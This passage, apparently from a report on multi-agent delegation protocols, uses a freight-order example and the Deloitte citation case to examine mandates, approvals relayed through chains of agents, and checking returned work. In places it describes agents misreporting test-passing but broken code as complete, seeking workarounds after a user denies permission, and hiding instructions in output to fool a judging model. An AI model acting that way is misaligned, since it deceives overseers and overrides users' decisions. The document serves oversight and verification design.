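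AP2 supplies evidence but does not decide who pays. Luke Gebb, American Express' head of global innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody had yet worked out what to do when the agent, rather than the merchant or the customer, made the error. In April, the company promised to credit its own cardholders in such cases, as long as the agent is registered with it and has shared what the customer asked for. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible, and a claim may fail if the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable".

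According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express followed this in October with a framework for recording the customer's instructions. The customer approves the instructions before the agent buys, and the issuer receives a token representing them. The Paypers reports that the approved instructions also set the scope of the payment credential the agent uses at checkout. The issuer could then refuse a purchase that doesn't match, rather than dispute it afterwards. The framework had no live integrations when it came out.

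### Beyond purchases

According to the AP2 documentation, the protocol's authorization model could apply more generally, and it allows new types of mandate. The FIDO Alliance has a separate working group on how people authorize agents to act for them, for payments and other uses. For example, a hospital could require a mandate before releasing a patient's records to an agent, or a cloud provider could require one before deleting a database.

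Payments suit the method unusually well because a card network or merchant stands between the agent and the result and can refuse, and because much of what matters is a number or an identity, which software can check. Software can also check which database an agent wants to delete. It can't check much about a request for a fair summary of a contract, and the remote agent can write a poor summary without reaching a point where anyone would ask for a mandate. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks with easily verified results, which need little trust, from tasks with subjective criteria, which need repeated feedback from a person.

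In the freight order, a mandate could cover the transport as well as the payment. C would not load the part until it had checked a signed list of permitted transport modes. That would preserve the "not by air" condition at the hop where it was lost, but C would have to ask for the mandate, B would have to pass it on, and all three vendors would need the same definition of "air".

### Signing too much

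A user who wants an agent to work undisturbed has a reason to sign a broad mandate, and AP2's general model doesn't require an open mandate to contain constraints. The agent drafts the text, and a busy user may approve it as readily as she accepts a website's terms. If she signed for "any freight under 5,000 euros", B would have proof that she had authorized air freight.

AP2 has several protections against this. The agent must repeat back what it understands the user to want, and the user must confirm it with a step such as a fingerprint. The documentation recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require her to come back and confirm. AP2's designers also argue that constraints limit the worst outcome even when the agent chooses badly.

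The last argument is convincing for money, because the mandate above limits her loss from a bad purchase to 4,999.99 euros, paid to one known seller. It is less convincing for the part itself. If cold in the cargo hold ruins a component worth 80,000 euros, the price limit doesn't reduce the damage that matters to her.

Narrower mandates also have drawbacks. To name an acceptable product, A must already know B's catalog, and the user must choose a seller before A has finished comparing them. For an unusual shipment, she would be safer approving B's final order herself. Open mandates make more sense for repeat purchases, where she knows the product and the seller.

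### Signing the wrong thing

A mandate also makes a mistake harder to dispute. Suppose agent A picks "TRN-OSL-EXPRESS" from B's catalog, not realizing that B sends express freight by plane. The user sees "Turin to Oslo, express", which sounds right for a Friday deadline, and signs. Every later check confirms that B supplied what she approved. Without a mandate, she could at least argue that nobody had proof of what she asked for.

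The promise from American Express might not help her either, because the issuer would compare the purchase with the instructions she approved and find that they match. She would have to show that the agent had misunderstood her before she signed, perhaps by using her conversation with it. AP2 has no constraint that would preserve her original sentence, but Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance has a field for it. Keeping her words beside the mandate would let a person judge whether A had translated them faithfully.

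The main reply is that with a mandate, A does the risky translation of the user's words once, on a screen in front of her, before anyone pays. In plain A2A, "not by air" may be dropped in a message between two companies, and she has no chance to object. She is also the only person in the chain who knows why the part shouldn't go by air.

This reply works better for wrong conditions than for missing ones. She would probably notice a limit of 50,000 euros, but she may not notice that a line about air freight is missing. Vendor A could reduce the risk by showing her original sentence next to the mandate and marking every condition that no constraint covers, though AP2 doesn't require this. In the freight order, the screen would show "not by air" as unchecked, and she could wait for B's final order and read the route before signing.

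## Passing questions, approvals and errors back to the user

A user who reads the route before she signs approves the plan as it stands then. If the ferry fills up an hour later, the carrier's agent must either choose for her or stop and ask. To ask, it would use one of A2A's two interrupted states. "Input required" is for information such as a pickup address, and "authorization required" is for things such as an access token for another service or a person's approval before a destructive action.

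Either state pauses one task at one company. Whether the question goes any further depends on the agent that receives it.

### How a pause moves up the chain

Section 7.6 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* covers authorization requests. An agent may have other ways to get permission, such as writing to a person directly, so the A2A pause is a fallback that makes the client responsible for obtaining it. The relay has four steps:

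1. The remote agent sets its task to "authorization required". It must attach a status message explaining what it needs, unless the two sides have already settled the details another way.
2. The client agent receives the paused task. It may grant the permission itself, ask a person, another agent or a service for it, or write back to correct or reject the request.
3. If the client agent is itself working on a task for somebody else, it may pause that task in the same way. It should then follow the same rules, including the one about the status message.
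4. The next client does the same, until the request reaches an agent that deals with a person.

The credential normally travels outside the A2A messages, over a secure connection straight to the agent that asked for it. In the 2025 version of A2A, the client instead obtained the credentials and supplied them in its next message. Companies can still agree to send credentials inside messages, but every agent on the way could then read them. The specification therefore recommends encrypting them and binding them to the agent that asked.

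### Restarting a payments service

In an example from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery software for agents, an on-call engineer asks an orchestrator agent to find out why checkout has slowed down and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator passes the work to a specialist agent, which reads logs and monitoring data without needing permission. The specialist finds that restarting the payments-api service would fix the problem, but an administrator has marked the restart tool "Needs Approval".

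In AGNTCY's design, the specialist pauses its task with the message "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." The orchestrator then pauses its own task, and the engineer sees the request. If he approves, an issuer creates a permission for that one restart, and the server that runs the tool checks the permission before acting.

Some of this already works. AGNTCY's software can block a tool call, notify a person's registered device and wait for an answer, but only within a single hop and on a short timer. Three pieces of the full design are missing:

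- **A declared operation.** This is the unregistered extension in which a client names the skill it wants to use.
- **A link between the two kinds of pause.** When a tool call runs into a "Needs Approval" rule, nothing yet moves the A2A task to "authorization required".
- **A format for the permission.** Vendors have no agreed object that ties the approval to the agent, the task and the action, and no common rules for checking it.

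AGNTCY's example of such an object resembles the task-scoped tokens proposed for OAuth. It contains the action "restart", the service, the task identifier and an expiry time. The engineer's objective is kept outside the object, in prose that only a person can judge. AGNTCY argues for the relay because it lets the engineer see this objective together with the action now proposed.

### What an approval covers

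Section 7.6.4 of the working draft of the A2A specification covers the limits of the paused state. According to AGNTCY's quotation, A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the resulting authorization. The pause itself grants no authorization, and an agent may not assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages on the same task unless its own software, the credential's issuer or an extension defines it that way.

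Suppose the user in the freight order gives in and approves a flight. C then finds that the flight is full and plans to book the next one. C may treat her approval as covering one flight, while B treats it as covering air freight for the whole order. A2A also has no standard message for withdrawing the approval if she changes her mind. Vendors could settle these points among themselves or through an extension. The A2A project has published the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), but it is still experimental and may change in ways that break compatibility.

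An approval can also leave the records inconsistent. If C receives the credential directly, it may resume work without waiting for a message from B. The specification advises B to keep a stream open, register for notifications or check the task regularly. If B does none of these, task 17 could still show "authorization required" after the part has left Turin.

The rules for in-task authorization set no deadline for an answer, so freight space can sell out while a request waits on someone's phone. Older web-service standards for human tasks supported deadlines and escalation.

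### Questions that the user never sees

The relay in section 7.6 covers only authorization. When a task needs input, the client continues it by sending a new message with the same task identifier. The specification has no matching procedure for passing a request for input upward, and a client agent may answer it from what it knows. The user would often want this. If C asks for the size of the crate and B already has it, B has no need to interrupt her.

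The same freedom lets B make decisions that belong to her. Suppose C finds the ferry full while it works on the booking:

| Time | Task 902, between B and C | Task 17, between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | Working | Working |
| 10:04:30 | Input required: "Ferry full. Cargo flight for 3,900 euros, arriving Thursday, or truck over the Øresund Bridge for 4,600, arriving Friday?" | Working |
| 10:04:40 | B answers "Cargo flight", and C resumes work | Working |
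| 10:06:19 | Completed | Working |
| 10:06:34 | Completed | Completed |

Task 17 never pauses, so agent A has nothing to pass on and the user has no chance to object. B sells the shipment for 4,650 euros, so it keeps 750 euros if it uses the flight and only 50 if it uses the truck. If A's order said "surface transport preferred", B could argue that a full ferry justified the flight.

C's programmers could have made their agent request authorization instead, but B would still be allowed to grant it. C might not notice whether B made the decision or passed on the user's, because B's reply has the role "user" either way. AGNTCY writes that a request goes up the chain until it reaches "something, ultimately someone, that can decide", but it reaches a person only if no agent on the way decides first.

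Researchers have also shown that a hostile remote agent can misuse a multi-turn exchange with a client agent out of the user's sight.

Agent A can reduce the risk by saying in its order which questions B should send back, for example "Ask before changing the means of transport, the price or the arrival date." B may still ignore this, since nothing enforces it, but the message would be evidence that B had no authority to make those changes.

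A question that is passed up to the user can lose details on the way, just as the order lost "not by air" on the way down. Each agent that pauses its task writes its own status message, and section 7.6 does not require it to copy the one it received. C might write, "The ferry is full, and shipping by air needs the customer's approval." B might shorten this to "The carrier needs approval for a change of service," and A might ask the user to approve an updated shipping option.

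Some software provides very little information to pass back to the user. When a login token is missing, for example, a policy in MuleSoft's product pauses the task with the message "To continue this task, additional authorization is required." That may be enough for a client program that already knows which token to fetch, but a person three companies away could not tell from it who was asking or what would happen if they agreed.

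### Failed and rejected tasks

In A2A, a task is "failed" if it ended with an error and "rejected" if the remote agent decided not to do the work, whether at the start or after beginning it. The status message is optional for both. A2A requires more explanation for a faulty request than for a job that failed halfway through, since every error response must include a code and a readable description.

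Rejections do not automatically reach the user either. Suppose C rejects the booking because it cannot promise delivery by Friday. B tries a second carrier, which accepts with a connection that leaves forty minutes to spare. Task 17 stays at "working", and the user learns that her part will arrive on Friday, but not that the first carrier could not promise it.

A good freight agent doesn't report every refusal, because finding a replacement is part of the service. Only refusals that bear on one of the user's conditions matter to her, and B has to recognize them. A sensible rule would be for B to pass on any reason for refusal that mentions the date, the price or the means of transport, even after it has found another carrier.

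If B gives up, it marks task 17 as failed. That closes the task, so agent A has to start a new exchange in the same context to ask why, and B decides how much to explain. Timing matters too, because a failure reported on Thursday night leaves the user no time to arrange another truck. Slow notice to affected parties was also a problem in the security-test incidents of 2026.

### Cancelling work further down

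What a cancellation achieves depends on how far the work has got. With the times from the traced order:

| User cancels at | State of the work | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | B is comparing routes | B can stop before anyone else has started |
| 10:04:00 | C is preparing the booking | C carries on unless B also cancels task 902 |
| 10:06:15 | C has reserved the space | B can still ask C to cancel, but a refund depends on C's terms |
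| 10:08:00 | Task 17 is completed | A receives an error, and the user needs a new order to undo the first |

In the second row, B could mark task 17 as canceled while C finishes the booking. The user would see "canceled", and a truck would still arrive to collect the part.

Developers run into this even within one company. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a developer describes a supervisor agent, a sub-agent and a third agent below that, each running as a separate service and communicating over HTTP and A2A. The developer asks how to make the signal reach the deepest active agent when a user clicks "cancel". Support in other software is uneven. The cancel operation in Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* does not work for remote agents. Cancellation with Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* is cooperative, so an agent that has already finished returns its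 final state.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* says that if an orchestrator loses its authority, nothing immediately stops all the agents working for it, and someone has to track down each one. BIAN, a standards association for banking, is promoting its own protocol, in which revocation reaches every later agent, as in the IETF draft on delegation chains, but the criticism is still fair for plain A2A.

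### A completed task with a wrong result

A remote agent that doesn't notice its own mistake marks the task as completed without any warning, and every agent above it may do the same. If the agent that delegated the task later notices a wrong flight number in the plan, it can't reopen the completed task.

Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, lists this among A2A's pitfalls. Work that needs review may have several task IDs, though they can all share one context ID. In the freight order, A would send its complaint as a new message that refers to task 17, and B might open task 18 for the correction. Task 17 would still be marked "completed" in both companies' records, so a manager who counted failures by task state would count it as a success.

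B could avoid this by setting task 17 to "input required", returning the draft plan and waiting for a yes before booking. Dougherty's own agents similarly prepare an action as a small form, such as a set of checkboxes for changing the labels on a software issue, which he can review and edit before anything happens. A form for the freight order could show the route, means of transport, price and arrival date, which would make a flight hard to miss.

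### Whether the person can judge the request

Even when a request makes it back through the whole chain of agents, a person still has to read it. The best figures on this come from coding agents, which ask a developer's permission before they run commands or change files. No comparable figures seem to exist for approvals relayed over A2A, which Dougherty describes as still little used.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are safe to approve, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with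 a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with that reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, and people may take more care with their own systems. But the drop during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

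Reports from actual use suggest the same habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on damage that agents do to users' files, examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. One example in the paper is a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs any code in the script.

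Of the 16 participants surveyed in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The sample is small, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

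Unlike these developers, the user in the freight order would receive one or two requests rather than fifty, so fatigue is less of a worry. But she is less able to judge them. A developer can read the command and often knows the machine it will run on, while she has never heard of the carrier and does not know what the alternatives cost.

### Fewer requests, better described

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Some of that gap must come from the difference between the two questions, because a plan can be safe and still be a bad idea. The gap still suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a single command.

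*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as one way to interrupt users less often. It also finds that the most common prompts in working products give the least information, usually a single-line raw command. Offering users better choices also helps. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* granted permissions with a defined limit 46.3% of the time when the researchers' system offered them, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. Such a limit might allow an agent to send email only to addresses within one company.

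For the freight order, a good request would need information from all three companies:

| Part of the request | What the user would read | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Reserve a cargo flight from Turin to Oslo, arriving Thursday | C |
| Reason | The ferry is full | C |
| Conflict with her order | "You asked for 'not by air'" | A |
| Alternative | Truck over the Øresund Bridge, arriving Friday, for 4,950 euros | C for the route, B for the price |
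| Extent of the approval | This flight only, until 11:00 | C |

A could add the third row itself, because it has her original words. The rest has to pass through B, which earns more if she never sees the fourth row.

A permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, according to an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). If the user approves a plan to use a truck and a ferry, for example, B still won't know what to do when the ferry is full. The user would do better to approve the plan and have B come back only if it can't keep to the plan.

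When the user refuses an action, A should pass on her reason as well as her answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way after someone denies them permission. This is useful when the person objects to one method, but feels like overreach when they object to the whole action. If A tells B only that the user rejected C's flight, B might book one with a carrier that doesn't ask for approval.

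Letting an automated reviewer decide solves the fatigue problem, but it is harder to do across companies. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions to judge whether the user authorized each action. When one Claude agent delegates to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic addresses this by checking the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. This is possible because Anthropic runs both agents.

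C has no access to the user's conversation with agent A, so a reviewer at C could easily mistake "Cargo flight" in a message with the role "user" for her consent. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that something in the session amounted to consent. A signed mandate from the user would give C's reviewer stronger evidence of her consent. For high-stakes changes to production systems, such as restarting a payments service, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

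## Checking returned work without seeing how it was done

When a vendor asks no questions during a job, the buyer has only the finished result to judge. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) was in this position in July 2025, when the consulting firm Deloitte gave it a 237-page review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's staff did the work with some help from AI but no A2A agents. Still, DEWR saw about as much of the work as a client agent sees of a remote agent's, because it had the whole document but knew only part of the method.

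Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading the published report. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, one passage credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field. Rudge had "never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous". He alerted the press, and on 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of suspect references. Crawford had confirmed that two of the works under her name did not exist. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney appeared under a false title.

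Five days later the journalist asked about a court case. The report misspelled the judge's name and attributed a quotation to the judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The journalist wrote, in emails that DEWR later released, that the order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. The report also cited the case by the number of an unrelated migration case in three places.

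DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool, running on DEWR's own systems, to analyse the framework's software. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, that its team had also used AI just before delivery to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

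Deloitte said in its letter that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR disagreed, replying that Deloitte's staff had apologized for badly transcribed citations without ever mentioning AI. It also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

Deloitte agreed to the refund and delivered a corrected report on 26 September, saying that its findings and recommendations had not changed. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that an official told senators in December that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. It also gives the report's price as A$439,000,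 so the refund was a little over a fifth of that. Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) covers similar suspicions about Deloitte's work for a Canadian province.

### Looking up the references

DEWR checked the footnotes before publication and, on 1 July, sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including broken links in eleven footnotes. The citations of Crawford's supposed books gave a publisher and a year but no web address, so checking links could not have exposed them.

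After the newspaper's enquiries, DEWR looked up the references one by one and marked each as "Accurate" or "Review required". DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* is a shorter Statement of Assurance that Deloitte delivered alongside the report, and it cites one of the same non-existent books. DEWR marked 13 of the 45 entries in its table for this document for review. They include the non-existent book and four sources that DEWR could not find. Most of the others had smaller mistakes, such as a wrong date, a wrong Senate committee or a garbled author's name.

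Five of the 45 sources were therefore missing or invented, about one in nine. Looking them all up is slow, and a buyer may want to check only some. Suppose that 10 of 100 references are false and the buyer picks 10 at random. The chance that the first is sound is 90 in 100, the chance that the second is also sound is then 89 in 99, and so on:

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 0.67

The buyer would find at least one false reference about 67% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance for other cases:

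| False references in 100 | 10 checked | 25 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 95% | Over 99% |

Finding one false reference usually gives the buyer enough reason to look up all the rest, as DEWR did. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single false reference, which may be the one that matters most. A sensible buyer would look up every source that a main conclusion depends on, then check a random sample of the others.

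These percentages assume that the checker recognizes a false reference on seeing it. Someone who only confirms that each source exists will pass a real article that says something else. If 5 of the 10 false references cite real articles in this way, that checker's chance of finding at least one false reference in 10 lookups falls from 67% to 42%. The Carney article was harder still to check. Its title was false but its author and journal were real, and Deloitte had cited it in support of a modular software design. In the enquiry, the journalist described the real article as an argument against excessive conditions on welfare payments.

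That example also bears on Deloitte's assurance that its findings had not changed. If a recommendation stays the same after its source is removed, the source was not supporting it. The recommendation may still be sound, but the buyer has to judge it on other evidence, such as the interviews and the software analysis. Five of the 45 entries in the table refer to interview records or documents "held on file", which an outside reader cannot look up.

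### Five ways to check an artifact

Looking up sources is one of several checks a buyer can make on an artifact. Xiong and colleagues point out that opaque execution makes verification harder, but each of these checks needs only the artifact and some help from outside. In the freight order, agent A could use all of them on the shipping plan that B returns:

| Check | What A could do | What A might miss |
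|---|---|---|
| Rerun or test it | Compare the date and price with the order, and add up the travel times | A condition that nobody turned into a test |
| Look up its sources | Ask the ferry company whether the booking exists | A real booking that C changes the next day |
| Compare independent answers | Ask a second freight agent for a plan | An error that both agents make |
| Ask another model | Have a model compare the plan with the user's own words | A false statement that fits her words |
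| Demand a proof | Have B prove that its price follows from the quotes it received | A cheaper quote that B never asked for |

#### Tests

Tests suit work whose results software can check, such as computer code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that studies what AI systems can do, measured how well passing tests indicates good work. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects with automated tests for the solutions.

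Four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed an industry test, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get, and METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on their abilities.

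Half is still a large gap, and taste explains only part of it. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors, where the change passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. An agent could wrongly report such a change as complete and cite the passing tests as evidence.

Failures this common are at least easy to detect by sampling. If half the changes that pass the tests in a large batch are bad, an expert who reviews five of them at random has about a 97% chance of finding a bad one. Sampling takes expert time, however, and a user who orders one shipment has no batch to sample.

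Rerunning the work is a stronger test, but the buyer needs the inputs, and physical work such as a truck journey can't be rerun. Eon's envelope of data context helps with the inputs, so a colleague with database access can repeat the query behind a number.

#### Independent answers

The buyer can put the same question to a second agent and compare the answers. This suits questions with one right answer, such as the cost of a customs form or the sailing time of a ferry. Two good translations of a letter will differ, so a difference between translations is little evidence of a mistake.

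Comparing two agents' answers works very well when their errors are independent. If each is right 95% of the time, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). But if both rely on the same carrier, and that carrier is wrong 5% of the time, they will both be wrong at least 5% of the time, 20 times as often, and their matching answers would look like confirmation.

Over A2A, the buyer cannot tell whether two agents rely on the same subcontractor, because agent cards do not list subcontractors. Two freight agents from different vendors may use the same carrier, timetable service or language model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on the same model creates a "cognitive monoculture". They also describe a more elaborate comparison, in which several agents check a result and those that give the majority answer share a reward. The reward discourages careless answers, but it also encourages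 checkers to give the answer they expect from the others. An attacker who ran many agents under different names could supply the majority alone.

#### Another model as judge

Having a model read the work is the only one of these checks that is both fast and usable on ordinary prose, since a model can read an artifact of any length in seconds. It works well for comparing two texts the buyer already has. For example, given the user's sentence and B's plan, a model can detect that she wrote "not by air" and that the plan contains a flight number.

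Checking a report only by reading it is weaker when its claims depend on facts outside the text. Crawford's supposed book had a plausible title, a real author and a real publisher, so a judge that could only read the report would have had little reason to doubt it. A judge with access to a library catalog could have searched for the book. Rudge caught the problem because he knew Crawford's field.

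The result also depends on the judge's instructions, as it did in Laws and colleagues' audits of sabotaged work. If a buyer asks only "Is this plan good?", the judge will probably miss more than if she had listed the conditions to check. Even if the judge correctly finds a plan bad, it may not be able to identify which agent caused the fault.

The remote agent also writes the text that the judge reads. Tomašev and colleagues list an attack in which the agent hides instructions in its work to make the judging model approve it. An honest vendor may also sway the judge, to a lesser degree, by putting a confident summary at the top of the document. The buyer can reduce both risks by having ordinary code extract the facts that matter, such as the date, the price and the means of transport, and showing the judge only those.

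A buyer can test a judge before trusting it by planting 20 false references in documents she knows to be sound and counting how many it flags. If it flags 15, it probably misses about a quarter of errors of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the judge finds other kinds of error. She should also count how often it flags sound references, because a judge that flags everything would find all 20.

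#### Proofs

Tomašev and colleagues consider cryptographic proofs the most certain option. With a zero-knowledge proof, a remote agent can show that a particular program produced the returned output from a particular input, without revealing the input. The client can check the proof almost at once, but producing it takes extra time and computing power.

Vendor B could use this to prove that it chose the cheapest of the quotes it received, while keeping the quotes and its margin private. However, the proof would cover only the calculation, not whether the quotes were genuine, whether B had asked enough carriers or whether the cheapest truck was roadworthy. The two sides must also agree on the program beforehand, which is reasonable for a price comparison but close to impossible for a consulting report.

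#### Buyers who cannot judge

All five checks assume that the buyer can carry them out or understand the answer. People often delegate work they lack the skill to do, and they may also lack the skill to check it. DEWR, for example, commissioned Deloitte for independent expert advice. Tomašev and colleagues would send such cases to a trusted third party, such as an auditing agent, a certified expert or a panel. Rudge did this job for DEWR seven weeks after the date on the report, though no one had appointed him. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that people who delegate for long enough lose the ability to judge what comes back, and they suggest giving people some tasks purely to keep them in practice.

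### Errors over several hops

Suppose the carrier in the freight order passes the ferry leg to a fourth agent, D, so that the order crosses three hops. If the work at each hop is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that the whole order is right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Over ten hops, it falls to about 60%.

The three agents' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the agents only go wrong on the same orders, the whole order is right 95% of the time, and if they never go wrong on the same order, 85%. Vendors who use the same model may be nearer the first case, since their agents would tend to misread the same sentence. More orders would then be entirely right, but comparing answers with a second freight agent that uses that model would help less, because it might misread the sentence too.

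Checking changes the chance that the order is right more than correlation does. If a check on the final result catches two-thirds of the errors and the agents correct them, the order is right about 95% of the time instead of 86%. A check of the same quality after every hop also gives about 95%.

A single check at the end is likely to be weaker than an earlier one, because an error can stop being visible on its way up the chain. B's message to C plainly omits "not by air", but the plan that A receives may not show the omission. Corrections also cost more at the end. Before 10:03, B can fix its message for free, but after the part has left Turin, vendor B has to pay for another shipment.

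### Monitoring results and monitoring process

Tomašev and colleagues treat the choice between outcome-level and process-level monitoring as one of the main decisions in any delegation. Outcome-level monitoring checks the final result and gives a pass or fail, a score or a written comment. Process-level monitoring follows the work in progress, including intermediate results, the resources used and the method. It takes more resources, so they reserve it for work that is long, critical or where "the how is as important as the what". The user's order looks like a routine booking, but her ban on air freight makes it work of this kind.

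They classify monitoring in four other ways as well:

- The client can ask the remote agent about its progress, or infer it from changes in a file system or database that they share.
- The client may see only what goes in and comes out (black box), or also the agent's reasoning and decisions (white box).
- The remote agent can hand over its data and drafts, or use cryptography to prove facts about them.
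- The client can monitor only the agent it hired, or rely on that agent's signed reports about the agents further down.

In the freight order, A monitors only B, and does so by asking B, without seeing how B works. Tomašev and colleagues say that this kind of black-box monitoring is common for third-party services. White-box monitoring has limits too, because a model's written account of its reasoning does not always match how it reached the answer. This weakens the case for forcing vendors to reveal their agents' reasoning.

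Their main proposal for keeping outcomes checkable is "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task and applies the same test to the parts.

Splitting work into parts that can be checked would help with only some of DEWR's review. The comparison of the software with the law could produce a list of mismatches that a programmer can confirm line by line, and the summary of the court case could link to numbered paragraphs. The recommendations, which DEWR wanted most, would not become testable if they were split further. Splitting also adds handovers, each of which can introduce errors. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for small, predictable tasks, negotiating and verifying may cost more than the work is worth.

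They would also change who closes a task. In A2A, the remote agent closes it by setting the state to "completed". In their framework, the agent's output is provisional until the client verifies it. The client then issues a signed statement that the agent completed the task to the given specification on a given date. This statement adds to the agent's reputation and releases the payment.

For work that is hard to verify, the framework assumes success unless the client objects within an agreed period. Both sides put up money, and a panel of people or agents settles any dispute. A 30-day period would have ended before DEWR received the first detailed list of false references on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. For errors found after the period ends, the framework lowers the supplier's reputation score but returns no money, whereas DEWR got its refund by asking.

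The extra assurance costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that users with little money will go without it. They therefore want a minimum level of reliability for everyone and mandatory checks for some kinds of work, such as work involving financial transactions or health data.

### Each agent vouching for those below it

A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that A usually can't monitor C as closely as B can, and propose that each agent monitor the one it hired. B checks C's work and sends A a short signed report along with its own status update. The report might include confirmation that C completed the subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and the resources C used. A then has to judge how well B monitors C, which it can do only if it has reason to trust B's methods. They propose that a trusted third party certify those methods.

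This fits opaque chains well because each company has to examine only its direct supplier. However, it relies heavily on a single score. A cannot interpret a score of 0.87 without knowing the scale and the test behind it. B also has an incentive to score C generously, because it chose C, profits from the choice and will look careless if it reports that C did badly.

Their paper describes two versions of this arrangement. In the section on monitoring, B sends A a signed summary, which could leave out C's name. In the section on completion, B forwards the whole chain of signed statements, including C's, and A checks B's own work and then checks that B verified C's. The first version lets B keep its suppliers confidential. The second gives A a signed statement from C, which B cannot write alone, and it would be better for the freight order if that statement had to include the means of transport.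 C could still sign a false statement, but A would know which company made it.

Deloitte's corrections show how much the reliability of a signed assurance depends on the check behind it. Its letter of 26 September described a comprehensive review of the report, directed by its chief risk officer. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that DEWR replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections. It does not describe the corrections, which may be minor. Still, the report needed them even though a senior officer had given a formal assurance while the firm was under close public attention.

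Tomašev and colleagues add a limit for long chains, which they call a liability firebreak. At certain points an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask her for new authority. In the freight order, vendor B would guarantee the whole shipment, whoever carried it, or ask her before hiring C. The guarantee would help the user even if every check had failed, but only for losses that vendor B can afford to cover. A ruined component worth 80,000 euros may be more than a small freight agent can pay for.

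### What the result cannot show

Some facts leave no mark on an artifact, however carefully the buyer reads it. Four kinds matter in a chain of agents:

- What happened to the buyer's data. B could sell the user's address and shipping habits, and its plan would read exactly the same.
- Which method the supplier used, where several methods give the same result. A machine part that arrives intact looks the same after a flight as after a truck journey.
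- What the supplier left out. A plan does not list the carriers that B never asked, and a consulting report does not say which of its reviews someone skipped.
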